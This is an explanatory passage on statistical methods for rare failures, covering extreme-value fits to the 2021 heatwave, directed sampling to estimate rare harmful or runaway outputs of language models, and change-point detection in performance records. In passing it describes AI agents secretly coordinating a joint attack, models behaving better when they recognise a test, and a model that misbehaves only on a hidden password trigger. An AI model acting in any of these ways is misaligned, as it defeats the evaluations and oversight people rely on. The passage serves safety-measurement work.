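In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke temperature records by several degrees and killed hundreds of people. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They took the highest value of each year and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution whose location parameter rose with global mean temperature.

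The distribution fit the data up to 2020 very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper limit at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. In 2021 the value was 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

Under the fitted model, the heatwave was impossible. Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. They first kept 2021 out of the data but rejected every distribution with an upper limit below 39.7 °C. This moved the shape parameter to about −0.2, made the fit to the earlier years noticeably worse, and still implied that such a heatwave would occur less than once in 10,000 years. They then included 2021 and estimated about once in 1,000 years, with a 95% interval that starts at 100 years and has no stated upper end. They found none of the three fits fully satisfying and used the last.

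The disagreement can be this large because the limit lies σ/|ξ| above the location. With the scale σ at 1.7 °C, as in the fit that includes 2021, the limit is 4.3 °C above the location when the shape ξ is −0.4 and 8.5 °C above it when ξ is −0.2. About 70 yearly maxima are too few to distinguish these two shapes reliably.

Philip and colleagues thought the 2021 heatwave might have been very bad luck, or that several processes might have amplified one another, so that it did not belong to the same population as earlier heatwaves. They assumed bad luck but left the other possibility open. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a strong ridge of high pressure, near-maximal midsummer sunshine, sinking air and winds from inland that kept the cool sea air away. Similar conditions were present in earlier heatwaves, but some of these conditions were exceptionally strong in 2021.

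Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, asked whether a better model, fitted without the 2021 temperatures, could have allowed for the event. They fitted four models to 1950–2020 data from 438 weather stations and counted the stations where the 2021 maximum was above the estimated limit.

| Model | Stations above their limit in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases as the only covariate | over 38% |
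| The same, with El Niño, drought and urbanization added | over 28% |
| Parameters also vary smoothly across the region | 10.3% |
| The model also allows one heatwave to hit many stations | 3.4% |

The largest improvement came from using data from nearby stations to help estimate each station's parameters. The result is still more favourable than a real forecast would have been. Zhang and colleagues developed the model after the event, and an earlier version without urbanization left 9.4% of stations with temperatures above their estimated limits. The 2021 limits also depend on that summer's drought and ocean readings, which nobody had in 2020. A limit above the observed temperature means only that the model allows the event, not that it gives a reliable estimate of its probability. Weather forecasters did predict the heat several days ahead, using current measurements and atmospheric physics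 instead of past maxima.

### Failures that come in clusters

A heatwave that raises the temperature at 100 stations is closer to one event than to 100. The same problem arises over time, when one extreme value makes another more likely soon afterwards. Statisticians measure this clustering with the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a record is stationary and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. If F(x) is the probability that a single observation is at most x, the largest of n observations satisfies

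P(M ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

for high values of x. In other words, n clustered observations produce the same maximum as nθ independent ones. The average size of a cluster is about 1/θ.

A simple way to estimate θ is to group the exceedances into clusters, ending a cluster once a chosen number of observations in a row stay below the threshold, and then divide the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. Suppose the 50 exceedances in the last section's example form ten clusters, perhaps because the tester tried many small variations of the same query. The estimate of θ is then 0.2. If she keeps only the worst score from each cluster and again estimates ξ as 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.16 to about 0.35, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.8. The first standard error was smaller largely because it counted related exceedances as independent observations.

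Clustering changes how failures are spread over time but not their average rate. If a system fails once per 1,000 uses on average, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent uses is 63%. If θ is 0.2, that chance is only 18%, but failures come about five at a time. A test without failures is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because the 3/m bound becomes 3/(θm). After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The tester cannot estimate θ from such a run, so she has to judge it from how she chose the trials.

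Failures can be even more dependent on one another when the systems under test can communicate. Suppose a tester runs several hundred AI agents at once, each meant to work alone, and they find a way to exchange messages and join in a single attack. Treating each agent as an independent trial would count one coordinated event as hundreds of failures and make the estimated failure rate look far more precise than it is.

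A short record may not show whether failures cluster or the underlying rate has gone up. Ten failures in one week could be a temporary burst or the start of a lasting increase.

### Borrowing from other records

When one record is too short, the most direct way to get more information is to pool it with similar records. In *Functional and variables selection in extreme value models* (2023), a study of river floods, models fitted to one station at a time gave wide intervals, mainly because the tail's shape parameter, ξ, was hard to estimate. Fitting all the stations in the basin together brought the shape estimates closer together and narrowed the intervals. If a tester had 50 exceedances from each of ten AI models, and their tails had the same shape, pooling them would reduce the standard error of ξ from 0.16 to 0.05.

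That condition may not hold even for rivers. *A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) found that one pooled method worked well at two stations in a closely matched group but surprisingly badly at a third. The paper also uses data from neighbouring stations to build a prior, then updates it with the station's own data. A poor estimate of the typical flood at a station made the prior for the location misleading but did much less harm to the prior for the shape. This is encouraging because, when a record is short, outside data are most needed for estimating the shape. As the station's own record grew longer, ordinary maximum likelihood came to perform as well as the Bayesian method.

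Pooling helps less with trends. In *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019), adding a straight-line trend to a pooled flood model did not noticeably improve its predictions for later years at stations left out of the fit.

Instead of assuming that the tail follows a trend over time, a forecaster can model it as depending on covariates that explain the change. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) advises choosing covariates that cause the extremes and, for projections, ones that climate models can simulate credibly. Each covariate adds at least one coefficient to estimate, and the forecaster must also predict the covariate. Greenhouse gas levels are fairly predictable over a decade, but it is harder to think of a measurable cause of AI failures whose value could be predicted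 for a model that does not exist yet.

The boldest kind of borrowing takes the tail from another industry. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for AI systems that have little failure data of their own. In his example, an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods in a delivery business's warehouse, and the analyst starts from the known distribution of picking times for older machines. To represent rare and extreme AI failures, the model replaces a time from that distribution, with a small probability ε, with one from a generalized Pareto distribution whose shape parameter ξ is positive. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and ξ at first and revise them as incidents accumulate. Alternatively, the analyst can start with the old distribution unchanged, refit it to the new data and check the fit.

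This makes the assumptions explicit and lets a company compare its process with and without AI. For the rarest losses, though, the answer depends almost entirely on the experts' choice of ξ. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5, with everything else the same, makes an extreme value of more than 50 scale units about 240 times as likely. New data reduce this dependence slowly, because if ε is one in 1,000, then 10,000 pickings produce only about ten values from the extreme part. The other 9,990 or so can show that ordinary performance resembles that of the old machines, but they contain almost no information about the tail. The borrowed tail is therefore most useful for testing how much a decision depends on it.

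### What a developer can hold fixed

Unlike a hydrologist, an AI developer can keep the system she studies unchanged, with the same parameters, instructions, tools and settings, and test it on queries drawn at random from a fixed pool. If she also resets the system between queries and scores every answer the same way, the scores are independent draws from a single distribution, as extreme-value theory assumes. She can then lengthen the record by running more queries.

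The resulting estimate is valid for that model and that pool, but people may start to ask the model different things once it is in use. She can adjust for some of this change if she records what kinds of query arrive, just as hydrologists can adjust for a city whose growth they have measured. Suppose a frozen model fails once in a million ordinary queries and 100 times in a million medical ones. If medical queries grow from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall rate rises from about two to about six per million. She can calculate this without fitting a trend, provided the failure rate within each kind stays the same. The calculation doesn't cover new kinds of query, or users who learn to get around the model's safeguards.

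Each new version of the model starts a new record. The developer can run the same pool of queries on it and compare the two versions' tails, and she may use the old tail's shape as a prior if she has reason to think the versions fail in similar ways. The flood records suggest that she should rely on the newest version's values and be wary of extending a trend across versions. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) recommends at least 20 to 30 years of data to estimate a 100-year wave height, and most AI systems will be replaced long before then. Being able to test a frozen model partly makes up for the short record, because the tester can choose inputs that make failures more likely instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

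## Estimating very small failure probabilities by directed sampling

A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses takes many random trials to measure. A million trials should produce about ten failures, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate will still be about 32% of its value. A tester who controls a frozen model can instead sample where failures are common and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. The two main ways of doing this are importance sampling and multilevel splitting. Unlike curve fitting, neither method has to assume a shape for the tail beyond the data, but both have to produce some failures.

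### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that an outcome x, such as a query or an answer, turns up in ordinary use. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the failure probability P is the average of h under p. The tester draws k outcomes from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are more common. An outcome that q makes 1,000 times too common should count for only a thousandth, so she gives each outcome the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and computes

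P̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

E[P̂] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x)h(x) = P.

This requires q to give some probability to every failure that can happen under p. The variance is

Var(P̂) = (1/k){Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) − P²}.

Plain sampling is the case q = p, where every weight is 1 and the variance is P(1 − P)/k. A proposal that drew only failures, each in proportion to its probability under p, would give every outcome the weight P and have zero variance. Building this proposal requires already knowing P, but a good proposal should resemble it.

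We can see from the term p²/q how a poor proposal misleads. Suppose that a system fails ten times in a million uses, once through mechanism A and nine times through mechanism B, and that the tester knows only about A. Her proposal produces an A failure in half of all draws, each with a weight of two in a million, and a B failure in one draw in a million, with a weight of 9. In 1,000 draws she will see about 500 A failures and almost certainly no B failure. Her estimate will then be about one failure per million uses, a tenth of the true rate, and the standard error she calculates from her sample will be only about 3% of that estimate.

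The estimator is still unbiased. About one run in 1,000 includes a B failure, which raises that run's estimate to roughly 9,000 per million and the average over all runs to ten per million. The true standard deviation is about 28 times P, but a sample without B failures does not reveal this.

A common precaution is to draw a fraction a of the outcomes from p itself. No weight can then exceed 1/a, and if a is one half, the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. This prevents the extreme estimates but does little to help find mechanism B, which would still appear in only about one in 200 runs of 1,000 draws.

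### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, approaches a rare event in stages. It needs a risk score for each input. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of inputs that score above a series of rising thresholds, the last of which, Fₘ, marks failure. Then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

The product may be tiny even though each factor is large enough to estimate from a few hundred samples.

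The tester starts with 200 random inputs and sets the first threshold so that 20 of them score above it. She makes small random changes to those 20 and rejects any change that takes an input back below the threshold. A further accept-or-reject rule keeps the changed inputs in the proportions that the original distribution would give them. Once she has 200 inputs above the first threshold, she sets the second the same way and repeats the process. Each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs, so five stages reach a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, with about 1,000 evaluations. Plain sampling would need a million evaluations to produce ten such events on average.

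Using fewer evaluations makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the inputs within a stage were independent, each factor would have a relative standard error of √[0.9/(0.1 × 200)], or 21%, and the product of five would have an error √5 times as large, or 47%. Raising the number per stage to 450, for 2,250 evaluations in total, would reduce the error to 32%, the same as with the million plain samples. In practice the error is larger because altered copies resemble their ancestors. If the 200 inputs in each later stage gave only as much information as 50 independent ones, the error of the smaller run would rise from 47% to about 87%.

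Splitting can also miss mechanism B. If B affects inputs whose scores are otherwise ordinary, the early stages discard the inputs closest to it. Splitting needs intermediate thresholds too, and these can't be set from a record of only passes and failures.

### Tests against known probabilities

Checking these methods requires rare events whose true probabilities are known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built such a test from three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from eight distributions such as fragments of Python code or Spanish text. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and chose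 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers favoured inputs that raised the target token's score. One chose each token independently, while the other accounted for how tokens work together. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal values. The better version of this method splits each input's values into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts across inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

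| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined internal values | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Even the best method was rough, since its loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have for a real failure.

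Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to that adjustment. Without it, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. These are *proper* scoring rules, which means a forecaster minimises her expected loss by reporting her honest estimate.

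They also adapted multilevel splitting to search the model's internal values instead of text. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, recombination did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's loss penalizes underestimates more, assigning 6.7 to a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 to a tenfold overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide how serious each kind of error is before judging which method is best.

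The comparison has two weaknesses at the lowest probabilities. The reference value for a probability of one in a billion is based on only about four observed events, so it has a standard error of 48%. Splitting may also reach internal values that no actual text would produce.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a question thousands of times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safeguards. When the models gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the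 models gave 10,000 random answers per question, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer was 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

These shares are sensitive to errors by the judge, another language model that rated the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of questions would have at least one answer rated harmful even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

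Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, drawing answers from a less safe variant of the same model. With 1,000 answers from the variant, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 answers sampled directly from the original model, and across their tests they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is a weak check for probabilities below about one in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain only about ten failures, and the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. They also left out questions for which direct sampling found no failure. One of their estimates, for the model Phi-4, is five in a trillion. Direct sampling cannot check a number that small, and the estimate could be far too low if the variant rarely fails in the way the original model most often does.

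Rewording a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. The worst rewording of the five-in-a-trillion question drew a harmful answer about once in 670 tries. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording another question raised the probability from about one in eight million to 28%. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a forecast for real use needs to cover many wordings.

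If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded queries and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every query in the second group closely resembled one in the first, which made the task easier than predicting the worst cases on new topics.

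The method needs access to the model's parameters and is harder to use on long answers. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of the weight would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 for a 500-token answer and 11 for 50,000 tokens of reasoning. At 50,000 tokens, a difference of one standard deviation would change the weight by a factor of about 70,000, so a few answers would dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

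### Which inputs to count

Multilevel splitting can work from prompts and responses alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RareTrap, searches for failures that waste computing power, such as a response of at least 20,000 tokens or one that repeats itself almost endlessly. Splitting needs prompts it can change in small steps, so RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, smaller model.

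In the run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about one random prompt in ten led to at least 878 tokens, one in 100 to at least 1,719, and one in 1,000 to at least 8,118. Roughly a third of the prompts beyond the last threshold reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the probabilities from each stage gives an estimated failure probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The run took 3,700 evaluations, and plain sampling would have produced about one failure in that many. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, after 1,900 evaluations.

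In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also ran plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

All these probabilities depend on how the random prompts are built. Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response 55% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of the time with prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a common test for comparing models, and say the results do not estimate how often users will encounter the failure. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they have little in common with ordinary questions.

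A developer with a product already in use can take the inputs from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most tests before release are unrepresentative and easy to recognise as tests. They start from conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial on about 1.3 million conversations. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, the researchers recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the models studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Most of the error came from simulating the product and its tools imperfectly, rather than from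 changes in what users asked.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all of the items in traditional evaluations. The realism of the simulated conversations seems to matter because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make traditional evaluations too optimistic.

Deployment simulation is still plain sampling, however, so it needs more samples to measure rarer failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A million samples would contain about five failures at that rate, but would have only about a 10% chance of containing any at a rate of one in ten million.

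Directed sampling could extend that range for some failures. A rate of one in ten million could mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one conversation in ten million fails every time. If every conversation carries the same risk, a tester could take a few hundred real conversations and use importance sampling on the model's answers to each. If the failures are confined to rare conversations, she would have to find those conversations. To weight the results of her search, she would also need to know how likely each one was to occur. A log of past conversations supplies examples, but it doesn't give the probability of a conversation outside the log. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users to generate such conversations. The estimate would then also depend on how well that model imitated real users.

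### Compared with extrapolation

Extrapolation requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. The earlier fit allowed anywhere from zero to 890 failures per million because the data did not determine that shape. Directed sampling avoids this problem by observing failures in the tail, which the developer can then examine and repair. But she has to assume that her search reaches all the important ways to fail.

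| Approach | Main assumption | Cost | Typical hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, including deployment simulation | Test inputs resemble later use | A million trials for ten failures at one in 100,000 | Sees no failure at all |
| Fitting a tail | The pattern of high scores continues up to failure | About 1,000 scored queries, no failures needed | Wrong shape, or a mechanism absent from the scores |
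| Importance sampling | The proposal covers every important route to failure | About 1,000 draws per question for Angell and colleagues, plus the search for a proposal | A confident underestimate |
| Multilevel splitting | Rising scores lead to every important route | 1,000 to 2,250 evaluations for one in 100,000, more if copies are alike | Early stages discard a route |

Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a failure that a search cannot find. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 seemingly random bits. No computer could feasibly find an input that gives one particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A search would fail in the same way if a model misbehaved only when its input contained a long secret password.

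This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimates based on a model's internal workings, even though their importance samplers did better. Their recombination method stopped improving with more samples and was still worse than importance sampling, so its independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

A directed search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The 3/m rule applies to the distribution the tester sampled, so 1,000 draws without a failure limit the failure rate under the proposal to 0.3%. If half of the draws came from the original distribution, the failure rate under that distribution could be up to twice as high, or 0.6%. Without a known share of draws from the original distribution, or some other limit on the weights, the draws give no useful bound for ordinary use. After such a search, the developer therefore still needs plain trials, or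 a reason to believe the search would have found the failure if it existed.

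## Detecting a change: in a finished record and as data arrive

A business that uses a chatbot over the internet cannot freeze the model as a developer can, and the provider may replace or adjust it without notice. Analysts can use change-point detection to look for such changes in two settings. With a finished record, they can search all the results for the date of a change, but when results are still arriving, they have to decide after each one whether to raise an alarm.

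### One change at an unknown date

Suppose an analyst has 40 weekly measurements of the percentage of a chatbot's answers that are unsafe. The measurements scatter around their average with a standard deviation s of one percentage point. If she suspects an update after week k, she can compare the average before it, m₁, with the average after it, m₂:

W(k) = (m₁ − m₂)² / {s²[1/k + 1/(n − k)]},

where n is 40. W is the squared difference between the averages, counted in standard errors. If nothing changed and she chose k in advance, W exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

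If she has no date in mind, she can calculate W for every possible split and keep the largest value. She leaves out splits in the first and last 15% of the record, where one of the averages would come from very few weeks. Suppose the largest W comes from splitting after week 12, with an average of 2.0% before and 2.9% after. Then W is 0.81/(1/12 + 1/28), or 6.8. If she had chosen week 12 beforehand, the chance of getting a W this large without a real change would have been less than 1%.

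But 3.84 is the wrong threshold, because she picked the best of 29 splits. In a long record with no change, the largest W exceeds 3.84 about 40% of the time. She should compare her result with the largest W that chance alone would produce. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the corrected 5% value as 8.68, so the averages have to differ by 2.9 standard errors instead of two. Her 6.8 is below even the 10% value of 7.12. Searching closer to the ends of the record raises the 5% value further, to 9.71 if she leaves out only 5% of the record at each end.

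The same procedure works for regressions, which relate one quantity to several others. The analyst fits the regression separately before and after each split and tests whether the coefficients differ. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, applies it to a forecasting equation for American GDP with seven coefficients and about 200 quarterly observations. The largest W is 27. If there were no break, the chance of a W at least that large would be about one in 3,000 according to the ordinary table and 0.8% according to Andrews's table, which allows for the search. Hansen then simulates many records without a break, repeats the search on each, and finds a W of 27 or more in 10.6% of them. He concludes that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples, even with Andrews's table, and recommends the simulation.

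*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines ten detection methods. One of them still makes the original mistake of trying every permitted split and comparing each result with the ordinary distribution for a date chosen in advance. The software limits the effect of this mistake by accepting a change only when several methods agree on it.

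A forecaster would most like to know about changes near the end of the record, where the search is weakest. Hansen describes an alternative test that checks whether the last few observations fit the old pattern worse than earlier blocks of the same length. This test needs many earlier blocks. With 16 older model releases and four new ones, there are only 13 overlapping earlier blocks, so even if nothing had changed, the newest block would fit worst about one time in 14.

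Dating a change is a separate problem from establishing that one occurred. For the GDP equation, one standard method gives a 90% interval for the date of 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious method gives 1981 to 2011. Hansen also tests for a change in the variance of the equation's errors, which fell from 14.8 to 4.9 in 1983. The evidence for this break is overwhelming, but the cautious method still gives an interval of 1980 to 1993.

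### Other things that look like a break

The test for the chatbot assumed that each week's deviation from the average was independent of the previous week's. Suppose the record is persistent, as river records are, and half of each week's deviation carries over to the next. An average over many weeks then has three times the variance that the formula assumes. In a long record, W would exceed even the corrected value of 8.68 more than half the time when no change had occurred. The analyst can replace s² with a variance that allows for the carry-over, but she has to estimate the carry-over from the same record, and a real shift in level makes it look larger than it is.

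A smooth curve can also look like a break. A quantity that grows with the square of time follows the same law throughout, but a single straight line fits it badly. Fitting a separate line to each half of the record removes 94% of the squared error. With little noise, a test of one line against two will therefore find a highly significant but false break in the middle of the record.

It is better to compare the two lines with a curve. The choice between them matters for forecasts because two lines imply that growth will continue at its new rate, while the curve implies that it will keep speeding up. Both may fit a short, noisy record about equally well.

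### Several changes and the price of each

When a record may contain several changes, testing every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. In *penalised segmentation*, the analyst divides the record into segments, adds up how poorly the data in each segment fit that segment's average, and adds a fixed penalty β for every change. She then looks for the division with the lowest total.

Suppose the record is 1, 2, 1, 5, 6, 5, misfit is measured by squared error, and each change adds a penalty β. With no change, the total is 25.3. One change after the third value reduces the misfit to 1.3, for a total of 1.3 + β. Making every value its own segment removes the misfit but adds 5β. The best answer is no change if the penalty is above 24, and five changes if it is below about 0.33. Any penalty in between gives the single change that most people would see, though real records seldom leave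 such a wide range.

To find the cheapest division, a computer can work through the record from left to right. Let F(t) be the lowest cost of dividing the first t observations, and C(s, t) the misfit of a single segment running from observation s + 1 to t. The last segment has to start somewhere, so

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s, t) + β].

Each step reuses the earlier answers, so the work grows with the square of the record's length rather than exponentially. PELT, which Killick and colleagues introduced in 2012, speeds this up by discarding starting points that can no longer lead to a lower total. If F(s) + C(s, t) is already at least F(t), then a division whose last segment starts after t will always have a total no higher than one whose last segment starts after s. The algorithm can therefore discard s and still find the exact minimum. *Binary segmentation*, which dates from 1974,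 finds the best single split, then repeats the search within each part. It never reconsiders an earlier split, so it can miss the division with the lowest total.

The analyst has to choose the size of the penalty, because this arithmetic doesn't determine it. A common choice, based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), grows with the logarithm of the record's length and assumes independent noise. If deviations carry over from one observation to the next, the penalty has to be larger, for the same reason that W was too large in the chatbot example.

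### How the methods do on real records

*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2022) tests how well such methods work outside simulations, using 37 real series such as oil prices, airport passengers and the flow of the Nile. Five people marked the changes in each series without seeing its name, dates or values. The study then ran 13 detection methods and a baseline that always outputs "no change".

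With default settings, no method did significantly better than the baseline. Binary segmentation had the highest average F1 score on series with a single variable, 0.70 compared with the baseline's 0.65. The F1 score combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. The baseline scores above zero because the researchers count the start of each series as a change that every method finds. Several methods did much worse than the baseline, mostly because they reported too many changes. The top score rose to 0.89 when the researchers chose the best settings for each series by looking at the answers, which an analyst with a new record doesn't have.

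Chavelli, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TSB-SEG*, repeated the exercise with 26 algorithms and 592 series, mostly from sensors on people and machines. When the number of changes was not given in advance, three penalised methods tied for the best average rank: PELT, binary segmentation, and a "bottom-up" method that starts with many small segments and merges them. A newer method, ClaSP, had a slightly higher average score but ranked in the bottom half on 39% of the series. The older methods are therefore hard to beat, but only with suitable settings. Chavelli and colleagues tuned each method on the same labels they used to score it, and with the worst settings they tried, the three leaders did worse than a method that places a single change in every series. The three did best with penalties around eight times the BIC value, perhaps partly because sensor readings usually resemble the ones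 just before them.

Software companies need to know which new version of a program made it slower. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 series from MongoDB, Oracle and SAP, labeled by 14 experts. The best settings raised the F1 scores of 12 methods by 28% on average, and results varied considerably between the companies' systems. At Mozilla, single algorithms often produced too many false alarms or missed too many real changes. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) reports that combining several algorithms with Mozilla's existing detector by voting raised the F1 score to 78.4%.

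Voting can also add false alarms. On seven series of 21 to 468 observations, each with one known change, Lukassen and colleagues found that a single automatically chosen method caught three changes and raised one false alarm, while a vote of ten methods caught six and raised four. They caution that seven series are too few to generalise from. Their series are closer in length to a record of AI releases than the sensor data in the benchmark of Chavelli and colleagues, where the shortest series has 240 observations.

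### How long a faster rate takes to show

A change in slope is harder to detect than a change in level because the old and new trend lines start close together. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 8 points a year and then starts rising by 15. Each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Epoch AI's interval for o1-mini implies. A new leading model comes out on the date of the change and every two months after that.

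Give the analyst a generous start and let her know both the date of the change and the old slope. She fits a line to the new releases alone and calculates the standard error of its slope as for the trend in yearly maxima. After six months she has four releases, at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months. Measured in years, their squared distances from the midpoint add up to 5/36, so the standard error is

1.5/√(5/36) ≈ 4.0 points a year.

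The true difference of 7 points a year is then 1.7 standard errors. After twelve months and seven releases, the squared distances add up to 28/36 and the standard error falls to 1.7 points a year. The difference is then 4.1 standard errors.

The last two columns of the table give the chance of detecting the change. One uses the ordinary cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, and the other uses 2.95, the cutoff that applies when the date of the change is found by searching.

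| Months since the change | Releases | Standard error of new slope (points a year) | True difference in standard errors | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 20% | 3% |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 41% | 11% |
| 8 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 90% | 62% |
| 12 | 7 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 98% | 88% |

The last column is a rough guide because Andrews's values assume that the explanatory variables keep the same distribution throughout the record, and the calendar date does not. A careful analyst would simulate the cutoff for her own release dates. She would also have to estimate the old slope, and using the 12 releases of the previous two years to do so would reduce the difference at twelve months from 4.1 to 3.8 standard errors.

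She could gain statistical power by assuming that progress sped up without a jump in level. The new line then has to start where the old one ended, and if she knows that point exactly, the difference is 2.9 standard errors after six months and 7.4 after twelve. The assumption is risky for AI because a new kind of model can raise the level and the slope at once. Actual records of AI progress present all of these problems together.

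### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

An analyst who watches data as they arrive can't simply repeat a 5% test every day. If each test used only that day's data, she would get a false alarm about once in 20 days. If each test used all the data so far, she would be certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *CHASM* (2026) instead measures an online method by its average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, which should be long, and its average delay in detecting a real change, which should be short.

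The oldest method designed for this trade-off is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. It compares two explanations of each new observation x. Let f₀(x) be its probability density before the change and f₁(x) the density after it. CUSUM keeps a running score S, which starts at zero:

S(new) = max{0, S(old) + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]}.

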